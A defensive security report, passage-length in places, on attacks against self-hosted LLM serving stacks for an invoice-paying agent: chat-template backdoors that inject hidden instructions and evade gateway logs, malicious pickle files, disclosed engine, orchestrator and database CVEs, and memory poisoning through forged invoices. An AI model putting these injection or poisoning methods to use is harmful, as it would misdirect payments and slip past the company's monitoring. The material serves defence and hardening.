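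### Chat templates

A chat template defines how the engine combines instructions, user messages and tool results into the model's input, with markers to separate them. It is usually written in Jinja, a small programming language, so it can contain conditions and loops. GGUF files usually store the template in their metadata, and other repositories keep it in a text file near the weights.

Anyone who republishes a model can edit the template without changing the weights. For example, they could add a condition that inserts an extra instruction whenever a conversation mentions an invoice. The model would behave normally in every other conversation, so a general quality test would probably miss the change.

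The company would also have trouble finding the instruction in its logs. The engine normally applies the template after the request has passed through the gateway, so the orchestrator and gateway logs show the prompt without the added text, and a prompt filter in the gateway misses it too. To see the instruction, the company has to log the final text that the engine gives to the model.

A digest check detects an edited template only if it covers the file that contains the template. In a GGUF file, editing the template changes the digest of the whole file. If a repository keeps the template separately, the digest of the weights stays the same, so the company must check the template too. The company can also read the template, which is usually short, compare it with the original publisher's version, and have the engine use a copy the company has approved.

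This argument is based on how templates work, and the model might not follow the added instruction. But it is more likely to follow an instruction placed beside the company's own than one hidden in an invoice, because there is even less to mark the instruction as outside text.

### How often attackers use these flaws

A disclosure may show that a researcher got an attack to work, but not how often criminals use the flaw. There is evidence of real attacks using ordinary pickle files. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face with hidden code that runs system commands when someone loads them, and CyberScoop reports that Hugging Face removed other malicious models after a researcher found them. Neither account gives a rate of attacks per download.

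There is much less evidence that attackers use the subtler flaws. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used the Hydra flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the first weights_only flaw a severity of 9.3 but doesn't mark it as known to have been exploited. It also lists an estimated 1.2% chance of exploitation, normally a forecast for the next 30 days.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also rates individual flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) includes CISA's assessment that a working demonstration of the Keras flaw exists, which is a weaker finding than a reported attack. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* includes a CISA rating of no exploitation for the second PyTorch flaw. CISA gave that rating on 30 January 2026, three days after the date on the record, so it is weak evidence about the following months.

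Attackers may have little need for these flaws while plain pickle files still work against people who load them without restrictions. Attackers may also have exploited the flaws unnoticed, since a malicious file can still load as a working model.

The number of CVEs is also a poor measure of the danger, because the vLLM override has two. OSV lists the first PyTorch flaw under the package name "torch" but the second under "pytorch", so a scanner that relied only on the newer entry would miss a server whose inventory lists the package as torch.

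### Loading a model more safely

The invoice company should prefer safetensors files. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the company can convert the weights to safetensors, but the conversion program has to open the pickle file and may run any code inside it. The company should do the conversion on a temporary machine with no credentials or network connection, copy off only the new safetensors file, and then delete the machine. Conversion removes the file's code but not any bad behaviour that the publisher trained into the weights.

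The company should keep trust_remote_code off and run a version of vLLM with all the fixes described above. If a model needs its own code to load, the simplest option is to choose another model. Otherwise, someone has to review that code as they would any other software that runs on the server.

Loading a model from Hugging Face by name usually fetches its latest files, which the publisher can change at any time. The company should pin the model to a revision, which identifies a specific version of the repository. It must pin any second repository separately, because in CVE-2025-66448 an auto_map entry could fetch code from a repository that the first pin didn't cover. The company can avoid the problem by copying every file to its own storage after review and loading only from there.

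Engine developers should calculate the size of each tensor from its shape and reject the file if the data doesn't match. Operators can't easily add this check, but they can reduce the need for it. The invoice agent never uploads a model, so the company can block the addresses that accept uploads and leave open only those that handle prompts.

Finally, the company can limit what a malicious file could access. For the Keras flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-1550* recommends reducing the privileges of the process that loads models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends blocking vLLM's access to untrusted repositories. An engine that loads reviewed files from local storage needs the GPUs, read access to one folder, and a connection to the gateway, but not the payment credential or internet access. Malicious code in that engine could still alter tool calls, so the payment system's own checks remain necessary.

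## Disclosed flaws in serving engines

Even when an engine has loaded a safe model, attackers can also reach the engine by sending messages to the address where it accepts prompts or to the channels that connect its processes. These channels often require no login.

### Why the internal channels have no login

vLLM's scheduler has to tell the worker on each GPU what to compute at each step, so the engine's processes exchange many messages for every answer.

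Many engines send these messages with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. One process opens a socket, which is an endpoint with an address, and the others connect to it. The same code works within one machine and between machines, because only the address changes. This helps when a model outgrows its server, but one setting can also open a private channel to outsiders.

ZeroMQ carries bytes, so the receiver has to turn them back into Python objects. The recv_pyobj function in ZeroMQ's Python package does this with pickle. A pickled message can run commands on the machine that opens it, just as a pickled model file can. An attacker can send such a message to any socket that accepts the connection, without waiting for someone to download a model.

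vLLM's service for moving KV cache data had no login because its developers expected only the engine's own processes to connect. However, PyTorch opened the service on every network interface. According to OSV, PyTorch's developers decided that this behaviour was intentional, so vLLM's developers had to work around it.

### ShadowMQ: one unsafe pattern in six projects

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, software for running Meta's models, passed messages from an open ZeroMQ socket straight to pickle. They then searched other engines and found nearly identical code. Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes the flaw in six projects.

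| Project | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a plain-text data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | NVIDIA added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Modular replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact binary format |
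| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but the copying that Oligo Security documents in detail starts with vLLM. Developers of the other engines may have made the same mistake independently, since recv_pyobj is the easy way to receive a Python object and its documentation rarely warns of the danger.

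Copied code is harder to repair than a shared package. SGLang's developers had pasted the code from vLLM into their own file, so the fix in vLLM did not repair SGLang's copy. A scanner would also have missed the flaw in SGLang, because it had no CVE at the time. If SGLang had used vLLM as a dependency, its users could have installed a fixed vLLM, and a scanner could have flagged the old one.

The repairs also protect against different attackers. NVIDIA's check uses an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the message if the codes differ. Outsiders don't have the key, but an attacker who controls one of the engine's processes may have it. That attacker could then send harmful pickled messages to the other processes. JSON and MessagePack offer the same attacker no built-in way to run code.

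The vLLM flaw exposed fewer deployments than the headlines suggested. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), it affected only vLLM's older engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when the operator split a model across several machines in a particular way. Its severity score of 8.0 is based on an attacker on a neighbouring network who already has some access.

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable engines.

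### New features, new channels

Similar flaws have kept appearing, mostly in features that divide an engine's work among machines. In disaggregation, for example, some machines process the prompt (prefill) and others generate the answer (decode). The prefill machines have to send their KV cache to the decode machines, so developers need to build another channel.

vLLM had this problem with Mooncake, a system that moves KV caches between machines. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), from March 2025, describes unsafe deserialization over ZeroMQ and scores it 9.0. Six weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) reported a similar flaw in the same integration, with sockets that listened on every network interface.

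A researcher found two more flaws in SGLang that let an attacker run code without logging in. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* traces them to disaggregation and to the feature for generating images and other media, and says that opening either feature to the network exposes the server. A third flaw was in a script for replaying saved requests. Version 0.5.10 addresses all three, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* described another open ZeroMQ socket in SGLang that uses pickle, this time in a backup system for models whose parts run on separate machines.

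KTransformers, a smaller engine, has two CVEs with almost the same description. NVD's *CVE-2026-26210* covers versions up to 0.5.3 and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) covers versions up to 0.6.3, so an operator who upgraded just past the first range may still have been exposed. Changing the messaging library doesn't help if the receiver still uses pickle. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) reports the same mistake in LightLLM, which used WebSockets for its disaggregation messages.

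According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy checked that a message was of the expected type only after pickle had decoded it, by which time any harmful code had already run. The attacker didn't have to connect to the engine's ZeroMQ socket. *CVE-2026-76850*, a blog post about the flaw, explains that a web request could set which machine the engine connected to, and that such requests needed no login unless the operator had set API keys. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

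These later records show that fixing one channel gives little assurance about the next, though none shows that the developers copied the code from an affected project.

### LMCache: pickle inside a safer format

LMCache stores KV caches outside GPU memory so that engines can reuse them. If every request from the invoice agent begins with the same long instructions, the engine doesn't have to process them again each time. LMCache can run inside vLLM or as a separate server. According to its PyPI page, a separate server keeps the cache even if the engine crashes. The separate server also needs a channel to the engine's workers.

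The developers used MessagePack for that channel. The format handles numbers, text, lists and other ordinary data, but it also lets a program define extra types and decide how to decode them. LMCache's server decoded one of its extra types with pickle while reading a message's arguments, before checking what kind of message it was, so a single message from a stranger could run code.

JFrog, a software security company, disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-105192 on 7 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that JFrog's advisory rates the flaw 9.8 when other machines can reach the server. By default, LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine, but operators have to change that to share a cache between machines. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines,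 made the server listen on every network interface. In the official container images, the server ran as root, the account with full administrator rights.

The flaw had no fix on the day of disclosure, but one now exists. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists versions from 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6 as affected. Parts of that entry are machine-written, but the version range comes from the advisory in GitHub's database. LMCache 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a list of permitted message types, makes the example deployments accept connections only from their own machine, and stops running the containers as root. It also changes the message format, so operators should upgrade the cache server and its workers together. By mid-November, LMCache had published version 0.5.7.

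OffSeq doesn't mention any added authentication for the socket, so a machine that can reach it may still be able to interfere with the cache, even if it can no longer run code there.

The upgrade may not fix LMCache's other flaws. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more published on 7 October, all in cache management or monitoring services that required no login. One service ran scripts sent to it, with a filter that attackers could bypass. Another revealed the server's environment variables, which often contain keys. Of the five flaws published that day, vuln.today marks only the pickle flaw as patched. It had found no public attack code for any of them, but JFrog did not give operators a way to check whether someone had already attacked their server.

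An older flaw on the same list, CVE-2026-10813, has a severity score of only 1.1 but could matter to the invoice company. LMCache shortened each image's identifier to one of 65,536 values, so two images could share one, and the cache could return results computed for the wrong image. If the values were evenly spread, a set of about 300 different images would have an even chance of containing a match. The rest of the prompt would probably have to match as well, but an agent that sends every scanned bill with the same instructions nearly meets that condition. The published flaw concerns a local user who creates matches deliberately, and LMCache has since fixed it.

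### A video that takes over the server

An attacker can also use the address that is meant to be open. For models that accept images and video, vLLM will fetch a video from a URL in the request and decode it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2 February 2026) describes how an attacker could take over the server by combining two flaws in that process.

The first flaw revealed where vLLM kept its data in memory. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions so that an attacker who manages to overwrite some of it doesn't know what is where. When vLLM received an invalid image, the image library Pillow produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM sent it to the client. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, this reduced the number of positions an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight.

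The second flaw was in the decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also appear inside video files. The decoder could overwrite data beyond the memory reserved for a picture. With the leaked address, an attacker could use this to make the server run their commands. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3, and version 0.14.1 fixed it.

vLLM's developers didn't write the decoder. They used OpenCV, a library for processing images and video, which comes with a copy of another library, FFmpeg, to read video files. A list of the server's Python packages would include OpenCV but probably not the FFmpeg inside it. An engine thus inherits flaws from libraries that its operator may not know are there, and passing a stranger's file to those libraries makes the flaws reachable over the network. The leak worked in a similar way, since an error message that is harmless on a programmer's screen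 became useful to an attacker once vLLM returned it.

Red Hat rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. vLLM doesn't require a login by default. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565*, setting an API key doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker can use an address that the key doesn't protect.

The full attack works only against servers that run a video model, so the invoice company would be safe from it if its model read only text. If the company used a video model to read scanned bills, a criminal might try to get a harmful file to the engine by emailing it to the agent. But the criminal would not normally see the engine's error messages, and would have to guess the memory address that they leak.

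### The Triton chain

In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). Triton runs some models in a separate Python process and exchanges data with it through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. This chain also began with an error message, triggered by a very large request, that revealed the region's private name.

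Triton also lets clients name a region of shared memory for faster transfers, but it didn't check whether that region was one of its own private ones. An attacker who had learned a private region's name could therefore read and write Triton's internal messages, and from there take control of the server. Here the internal channel wasn't on the network, but outsiders could reach it through the public interface. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

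### Hardening an engine

The invoice company can protect its engine with six measures. The third depends mostly on the engine's developers, although the company can choose versions that include it.

1. Put a proxy with a login in front of the engine, and let through only the addresses that the agent uses. A proxy would have stopped strangers from using the vLLM video chain, the Triton chain and the web request that LMDeploy accepted. It would not have stopped a customer with a valid login from sending a harmful video, and it gives no protection against ShadowMQ or the LMCache flaw if the internal sockets remain open beside it.

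2. Keep internal channels on one machine, or on a private network if the engine needs several. This would have kept outsiders away from the ShadowMQ sockets, LMCache and KTransformers. The company should test it by trying to connect from another machine, because a service may ignore the address in its settings, as PyTorch did. It should also block unnecessary outgoing connections, since LMDeploy could be told to connect to an attacker. A private network doesn't protect the engine from a compromised machine inside it, and JFrog warns that any host that can still reach LMCache's port can run code. The video and Triton chains used the public interface, so this measure would not have stopped them.

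3. Use message formats that can carry only listed types of data. This removes the pickle flaws even when the sender is a compromised machine on the private network. The receiver has to apply the list before decoding anything, and the list must cover extra types like the one in LMCache. Such a format would not have helped with LMCache's script service, which ran code by design, or with the memory errors in the video decoder. Even valid types can contain bad values. Before version 0.30.0, according to The Hacker News, one malformed value in a request could crash a vLLM engine connected to LMCache's server.

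4. Restrict the media that the engine fetches and decodes. The invoice agent has no use for video, so the company should turn it off, which would have stopped the vLLM chain. A company that needs video can allow downloads only from its own storage, but a harmful file that someone has uploaded there would still get through. Converting files first, in a separate process without credentials, would expose that process to the decoder's flaws instead of the engine. Media restrictions have no effect on ShadowMQ, LMCache or Triton.

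5. Run the engine and its cache server under an account with few privileges. This would not have stopped any of these attackers from running code. It would have limited what they could do next, especially on LMCache servers that ran as root, where the attacker's code had full control of the container. Without root, the attacker could still read prompts and change tool calls. A sandbox can add further limits.

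6. Install security fixes quickly, for the cache server and media libraries as well as the engine. An operator who had moved to vLLM 0.14.1 or Triton 25.07 would have been safe from those chains once the details became widely known. Fast patching did nothing for LMCache users on 7 October, when there was no fixed release, or for users of Sarathi-Serve, which still had none when Oligo Security published its findings. Until a fix arrives, the company can close the affected port or switch off the feature. If the invoice agent can work without a shared cache, even more slowly, the company can simply shut LMCache down.

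## Disclosed flaws in orchestrators and memory services

Orchestrators and memory services have to keep their data between requests, whereas an inference engine can discard most of its data after answering one. An agent that pays bills, for example, must recognise its suppliers and resume unfinished tasks after a crash. Some of the serious flaws that researchers have disclosed since early 2025 arise when a program reloads this saved data. Others let strangers run code on the server or change the data directly.

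### What the software saves, and why reloading it is risky

An orchestrator stores workflow definitions, which list an agent's steps and prompts and sometimes include Python code for a step. It also stores a description and an address for each tool. Its checkpoints hold details of unfinished tasks, such as a note that the cleaning firm's payment has not yet gone out.

A memory service often saves an embedding with each record. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so a search for "cleaning bill" can find a note about "janitorial services". A vector database is designed for this kind of search.

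Suppose the agent stops halfway through the invoice. The running program holds the invoice as a Python object, with a date, an amount and functions that work on them, but a database can store only bytes. The developer could save the values and write code to rebuild the object later. Orchestration libraries can do this automatically by saving a label for the object's type alongside its values. When the program restarts, the library reads the label and builds an object of that type. An attacker who can write a label can therefore choose what the program builds, and building some objects runs code, as loading a pickle file can.

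### LangChain and LangGraph

The LangChain library marks its saved objects with the key "lc". A user's own data might contain the same key, so the library has to escape such data, which means marking it so that the loader treats it as plain data. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* explains that LangChain's saving functions left out this step, so on reload the library treated the user's data as one of its own objects.

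An attacker could use this to extract the server's environment variables and possibly to run code, according to Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664*. The harmful data can also arrive in a model's response, so the attacker may not need access to the server. For example, a forged invoice could cause the model to include the key in its output, which the orchestrator would then save and reload. If the company keeps the gateway key or the payment credential in environment variables, as many do, the attacker could obtain it.

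OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) scores the flaw 9.3 and lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions. The mistake was in the saving functions, so data saved by an older version may still contain unescaped keys. After upgrading, the company should delete old saved conversations that it doesn't need.

LangGraph's flaw, CVE-2025-64439, was in the code that reloads checkpoints. In its "json" mode, the default serializer rebuilt custom objects as well as reading plain JSON data, which cannot run code by itself. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-64439* warns that a malicious checkpoint could run any Python code when reloaded. The attacker first had to get the application to save such a checkpoint. OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) scores the flaw 7.4, assuming the attacker already has some access.

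Version 3.0 of langgraph-checkpoint fixes the flaw by stopping the serializer from rebuilding custom objects saved in that mode. Because langgraph-checkpoint is a separate package, an operator who checks only LangGraph's version could miss an outdated copy.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that mention language-model software, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each.

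Existing scanners can therefore match these flaws to installed versions. But Shifat and colleagues also found that advisories have no standard field to show whether a model's output can trigger a flaw. That information affects which flaws to repair first. For the invoice company, a deserialization flaw that only an administrator can trigger is less urgent than one that anybody can trigger by emailing a PDF.

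### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by dragging components across a screen. Users can also add components written in Python, so Langflow has to run code they send, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to exploit this.

The flaw with the longest record of attacks, CVE-2025-3248, was in a server endpoint that checked whether a user's code was valid. The endpoint required no login and ran whatever code it received (Help Net Security, *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)*, 2025). Anyone who could reach it could run commands on the server. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login.

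CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) includes CISA's assessment that attackers were already exploiting the flaw and could automate the attack. Attacks may have continued long after the fix. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) collects social-media posts from November 2026 about someone using the flaw on a decoy server to look for AI providers' keys. Such posts are weak evidence, but the attack would still work on any server that nobody had upgraded.

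The login requirement did not cover the address for public workflows, which Langflow lets companies publish for visitors to use without an account. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* explains that this address also accepted a replacement workflow definition from the visitor and ran any code it contained. The server should have accepted only inputs from visitors and loaded the definition from its own storage. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, reported in March that attackers were already using this flaw. Version 1.9.0 fixed it.

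That version also fixed CVE-2026-5027, which let attackers write files anywhere on the server because Langflow didn't check the names of uploaded files. According to The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026), decoy servers run by the security company VulnCheck recorded attackers writing what appeared to be test files. The writes showed that the method worked, but the decoys did not record what the attackers would have done next.

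In August 2026, IBM, which owns the company that maintains Langflow, disclosed three more flaws that could let attackers run code. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that one let a logged-in user bypass the setting that disables custom components, much as vLLM ran a model's code even when operators had refused to allow it. A week later, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768, which let anyone run Python code without logging in. Pentest-Tools.com's *Langflow OSS &lt;=1.12.2* (2026) lists another flaw that needs no login, published on 7 October and affecting versions up to 1.12.2.

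The record suggests that fixing one address at a time doesn't work well for a program designed to run its users' code, because every address that can run code needs the right check, and each new feature can add another such address. Default settings make the problem worse. The Stack quotes a security executive who says that Langflow ships with login switched off, and it cites a count of 7,000 Langflow servers exposed to the internet, though the count doesn't show how many run a vulnerable version.

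If the invoice company uses Langflow, it should keep the server off the internet and assume that anyone who can edit a workflow can also run commands on the server. It should be equally careful with workflows from other people. Gridinsoft's *ChromaDB CVE-2026-45829 Allows Pre-Auth Server Takeover* mentions a flaw in Flowise, a similar program, that let a malicious workflow run commands on the server when someone imported it. So a free invoice-processing workflow from a forum could be as dangerous as a pickle file from an unknown publisher.

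### What attackers take from an orchestrator

The security company Sekoia set up a decoy Flowise server to study attacks on AI software. One attacker stole its credentials and also tried to misuse its agent. This shows that some attackers are interested in the agent as well as the machine, though a single case can't show how common this is.

Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys first recorded attackers looking for AI credentials in May 2026. By November, they had recorded 1,756 attempts from 406 internet addresses, using 27 flaws. OpenAI keys were the most common target, with 1,085 attempts, followed by Anthropic's with 778.

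These attempts are a small part of all credential theft, since the same decoys produced about 99,000 records of it in October alone. They also don't show how many keys attackers obtained from real companies. How soon attackers start looking for AI keys may matter more to operators. Attackers had used older Langflow flaws for months before they searched for AI keys through them, but with newer Langflow flaws they began within a week, so a company that installs updates once a month would be too late.

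An orchestrator package can also contain malicious code when users install it. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* describes two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI that collected credentials whenever Python started on a machine with the package installed. The malware also requested new access tokens, so short-lived credentials gave less protection than usual.

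### Redis, Milvus and Chroma

Redis is a widely used key-value database, and Milvus and Chroma are vector databases. Developers can use any of them as an agent's memory service. The table lists the main flaws disclosed between October 2025 and mid-2026.

| Store and flaw | Who could attack | What they gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis, CVE-2025-49844 | Anyone with a login, or anyone at all if the server required none | Commands on the server | 8.2.2, or the update of 3 October 2025 for one of four older release lines |
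| Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | Anyone who could reach its proxy | Administrator rights over all the data | 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | Anyone who could reach its management port | Control of data and credentials | 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | Anyone who could reach its Python server | Commands on the server | None as of version 1.5.8, in May 2026 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45833 | A user allowed to update a collection | Commands on the server | Affects 0.4.17 and later |

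The Redis flaw had been in the code for about 13 years when researchers at Wiz found it, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49844*. Redis lets users send it small scripts in the Lua language, which it runs in a sandbox. A malicious script could make Redis keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which could let the attacker escape the sandbox and run commands on the server. Redis' *Security Advisory CVE-2025-49844* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

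An attacker needs a login, but some servers run with default settings that don't require one, according to Beazley Security's *RediShell*. Operators who can't upgrade immediately can block the commands that run scripts, as Security Affairs' *Redis patches 13-Year-Old Lua flaw enabling Remote Code Execution* explains. Some customers of Redis' commercial edition had to upgrade twice because the company first listed 7.22.2-14 as a fixed version in its advisory, then corrected it to 7.22.2-20 weeks later.

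The Milvus flaws could harm the invoice company even if the attacker never ran any code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) describes a way to bypass every login check in Milvus's proxy and then read, change or delete data. Three months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) reported that Milvus also offered its full interface, without a login, on a port meant for monitoring and management, and NVD's *CVE-2026-26190* adds that this port was open by default. With either flaw, an attacker could have changed only the cleaning firm's account number. Operators who had installed the November fix for the first flaw still needed the February fix for the second.

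*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) traces Chroma's flaw to two mistakes in the code. A client that creates a collection, Chroma's term for a group of records, can choose the model that computes its embeddings. Chroma's Python server downloads that model from Hugging Face. The client can also set trust_remote_code to true, which makes the server run any code in the model's repository. In vLLM the operator controls that setting, but in Chroma a stranger could turn it on.

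The server checked the client's login only after loading the model. It then rejected the request with an error, so from the outside the attack looked like a failed call. By then the attacker's code was already running, with access to the server's keys and all its stored data.

Tonglet, of the security company HiddenLayer, says the company first contacted Chroma's developers on 17 February 2026 and tried three more times before it published the flaw in May. Of the Chroma servers HiddenLayer found on the internet, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the vulnerable feature. The share that attackers could take over is probably lower, because Chroma also has a Rust server that doesn't have the flaw. Tonglet recommends switching to the Rust server. Operators who stay with the Python server should let only trusted machines connect to it.

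Chroma needs to stop accepting trust_remote_code from clients whenever they create or update a collection. Moving the login check to the right place would not be enough. Averlon's *CVE-2026-45833* describes a similar attack by a logged-in user with permission to update a collection.

### False records that need no software flaw

Even a fully patched database is open to memory poisoning, because it will save a false record if the agent submits one. The MINJA attack, described in the first section, usually succeeded using only ordinary queries to the agent.

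Patching doesn't address this because no component has malfunctioned. The agent has a valid login and permission to write, and the database stores exactly what it receives. Checking a digest wouldn't catch the problem, because a digest can show that a record hasn't changed but not that it was true to begin with. Safe serialization doesn't help either, because a criminal's account number is valid text.

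MINJA's success rate may not apply to the invoice agent. MINJA's attacker could question the agent directly, whereas a criminal who emails invoices may never see a reply. But the criminal also needs to do less, since one believable note about a change of bank could be enough if the company takes payment details from the agent's memory.

Someone investigating a bad record has to work out which kind of attack produced it. If an intruder changed the cleaning firm's account number through the Milvus flaw, the company must patch the database and then repair the records. If the agent copied the number from a forged PDF, the company has to change what the agent may write instead of patching the database. Without a record of who wrote each entry, the two cases can look identical.

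### Protecting the supplier records

The invoice company can start by dividing its saved data according to what each entry can affect. The periods in this table are examples.

| Entry | Who may write it | When it expires | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Finance staff, in the payment system | After a yearly check with the supplier | Payments |
| Payment history | The payment system | When accounting rules allow | Warnings about unusual amounts |
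| Notes from emails and invoices | The agent | After 90 days | Questions and drafts for staff |
| Checkpoint | The orchestrator | When the invoice is settled | The current invoice |

The payment system keeps its own list of account numbers, so the payment tool needs only a supplier's identifier and an amount, and should reject any other input. This is especially important if the tool runs on a Model Context Protocol server that serves several agents. That server should require each agent to log in and should check every argument itself, because the arguments come from a model that may have processed a forged invoice.

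Each program needs its own login to the memory service, with only the permissions in the table. The company should also restrict which machines can connect, since Chroma ran the attacker's code before checking the login and attackers could bypass the check in Milvus. Neither measure stops a compromised orchestrator, which has a valid login and a permitted address.

If the company runs agents for several customers, giving each customer a separate collection in a shared database is weak protection. In Redis and Chroma, a user with limited permissions could take over the whole server and reach every customer's records. As with engines, a separate process for each customer limits the damage if each process runs under its own operating-system account.

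Checkpoints should contain only plain data, such as text, numbers and dates. When the orchestrator restarts, its own code should check each field and then build the invoice object. Developers have to write and maintain that code, but a saved label can no longer determine what the program builds. This would have prevented the harm from both the LangChain and LangGraph flaws.

Every entry also needs a record of its origin. For a note about the cleaning firm, the record should include the program that wrote the note, the time, and the email or invoice it came from. The orchestrator should add these details instead of the model, because a forged invoice might persuade the model to name finance staff as the source. If the agent later summarizes several notes, the summary should list all of their sources. The company should keep these records where the memory service's administrator account can't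 change them. Otherwise, an intruder who used one of the Milvus flaws might be able to falsify them as well.

Expiry limits how long an undetected false note can mislead the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the note the next morning. Notes about a supplier that sends one invoice a year would also expire before the next invoice arrived, so staff would have to answer the agent's questions again.

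The memory service should keep the old version of an entry whenever it saves a new one, so that staff can roll back changes. Suppose the company learns in May that an invoice from March was forged. Restoring the whole database to its state in February would also erase two months of genuine notes. With a record of each entry's origins, staff can instead find every entry based on that invoice, including summaries, and restore earlier versions of only those entries. They should also delete any checkpoints that contain the false notes, or a resumed task could write them back. Rollback can't recover money, so staff still have to review each payment the agent requested after reading the false notes.

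## Experiments on running servers: mixed-up requests and altered weights

The invoice company could check the digest of every file on its server and still get a wrong answer from a sound model. Some failures begin only after the engine has loaded its files, when it mixes up requests it is processing together or when the weights change in GPU memory. Researchers can find these failures only by running a server and trying to make it fail.

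### How requests come to share state

The engine keeps a set of numbers for each token of a prompt in the KV cache, which it divides into blocks of GPU memory. When a request ends, the engine gives that request's blocks to other requests. If a new request reads old numbers still in a block, the model continues from someone else's text.

Batching also connects requests. Fetching weights from memory is slow, so the engine applies each weight it fetches to several requests at once. It stacks the requests in one large array, and the code on the GPU calculates where each one begins. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw in which that calculation produced a number too large for its data type. The GPU then read from the wrong place, and a request could receive part or all of another user's result. vLLM 0.27.0 fixed the flaw. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes a related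 flaw that left part of an array unfilled, so the array kept whatever was previously in GPU memory, possibly other users' data.

Prefix sharing deliberately reuses cached numbers. In nearly all chat models, a token's numbers don't depend on the tokens after it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same numbers for that text. Reusing them doesn't change the answers as long as the engine matches each prompt to the right cached blocks.

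### GRIEF: testing an engine with timed traffic

Fuzzing tests software by sending it huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when two customers' requests overlap by a few milliseconds. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a fuzzer whose input is a whole stretch of traffic.

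This input, called a trace, is a timed list of events. In each event, a client sends a request, cancels one, disconnects or waits. Every request is valid and belongs to a prompt family, a group of requests with identical text. GRIEF can therefore run the same prompt alone, alongside other requests or at a different time, and attribute a changed answer to the engine instead of the wording.

GRIEF runs a trace, measures delays, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the traces that put the engine under unusual strain. It then alters them in three ways:

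- It shifts the times of events, which changes which requests share a batch.
- It adds, removes or edits events, for example by cancelling a request halfway through.
- It splices traces together. A directed version lines up a trace that fills the cache with one that puts the cache under pressure, since faults in reusing blocks are most likely there.

After each run, GRIEF looks for crashes, timeouts, long delays, corrupted output and cache memory that the engine never freed. These are only signs of a possible bug, because heavy load can also slow a server and a model can word the same answer differently from one run to the next.

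GRIEF therefore replays the suspect trace under controlled conditions, with the model always choosing its most likely token, and finds the first token where the two outputs differ. It then compares log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each possible token in the replay:

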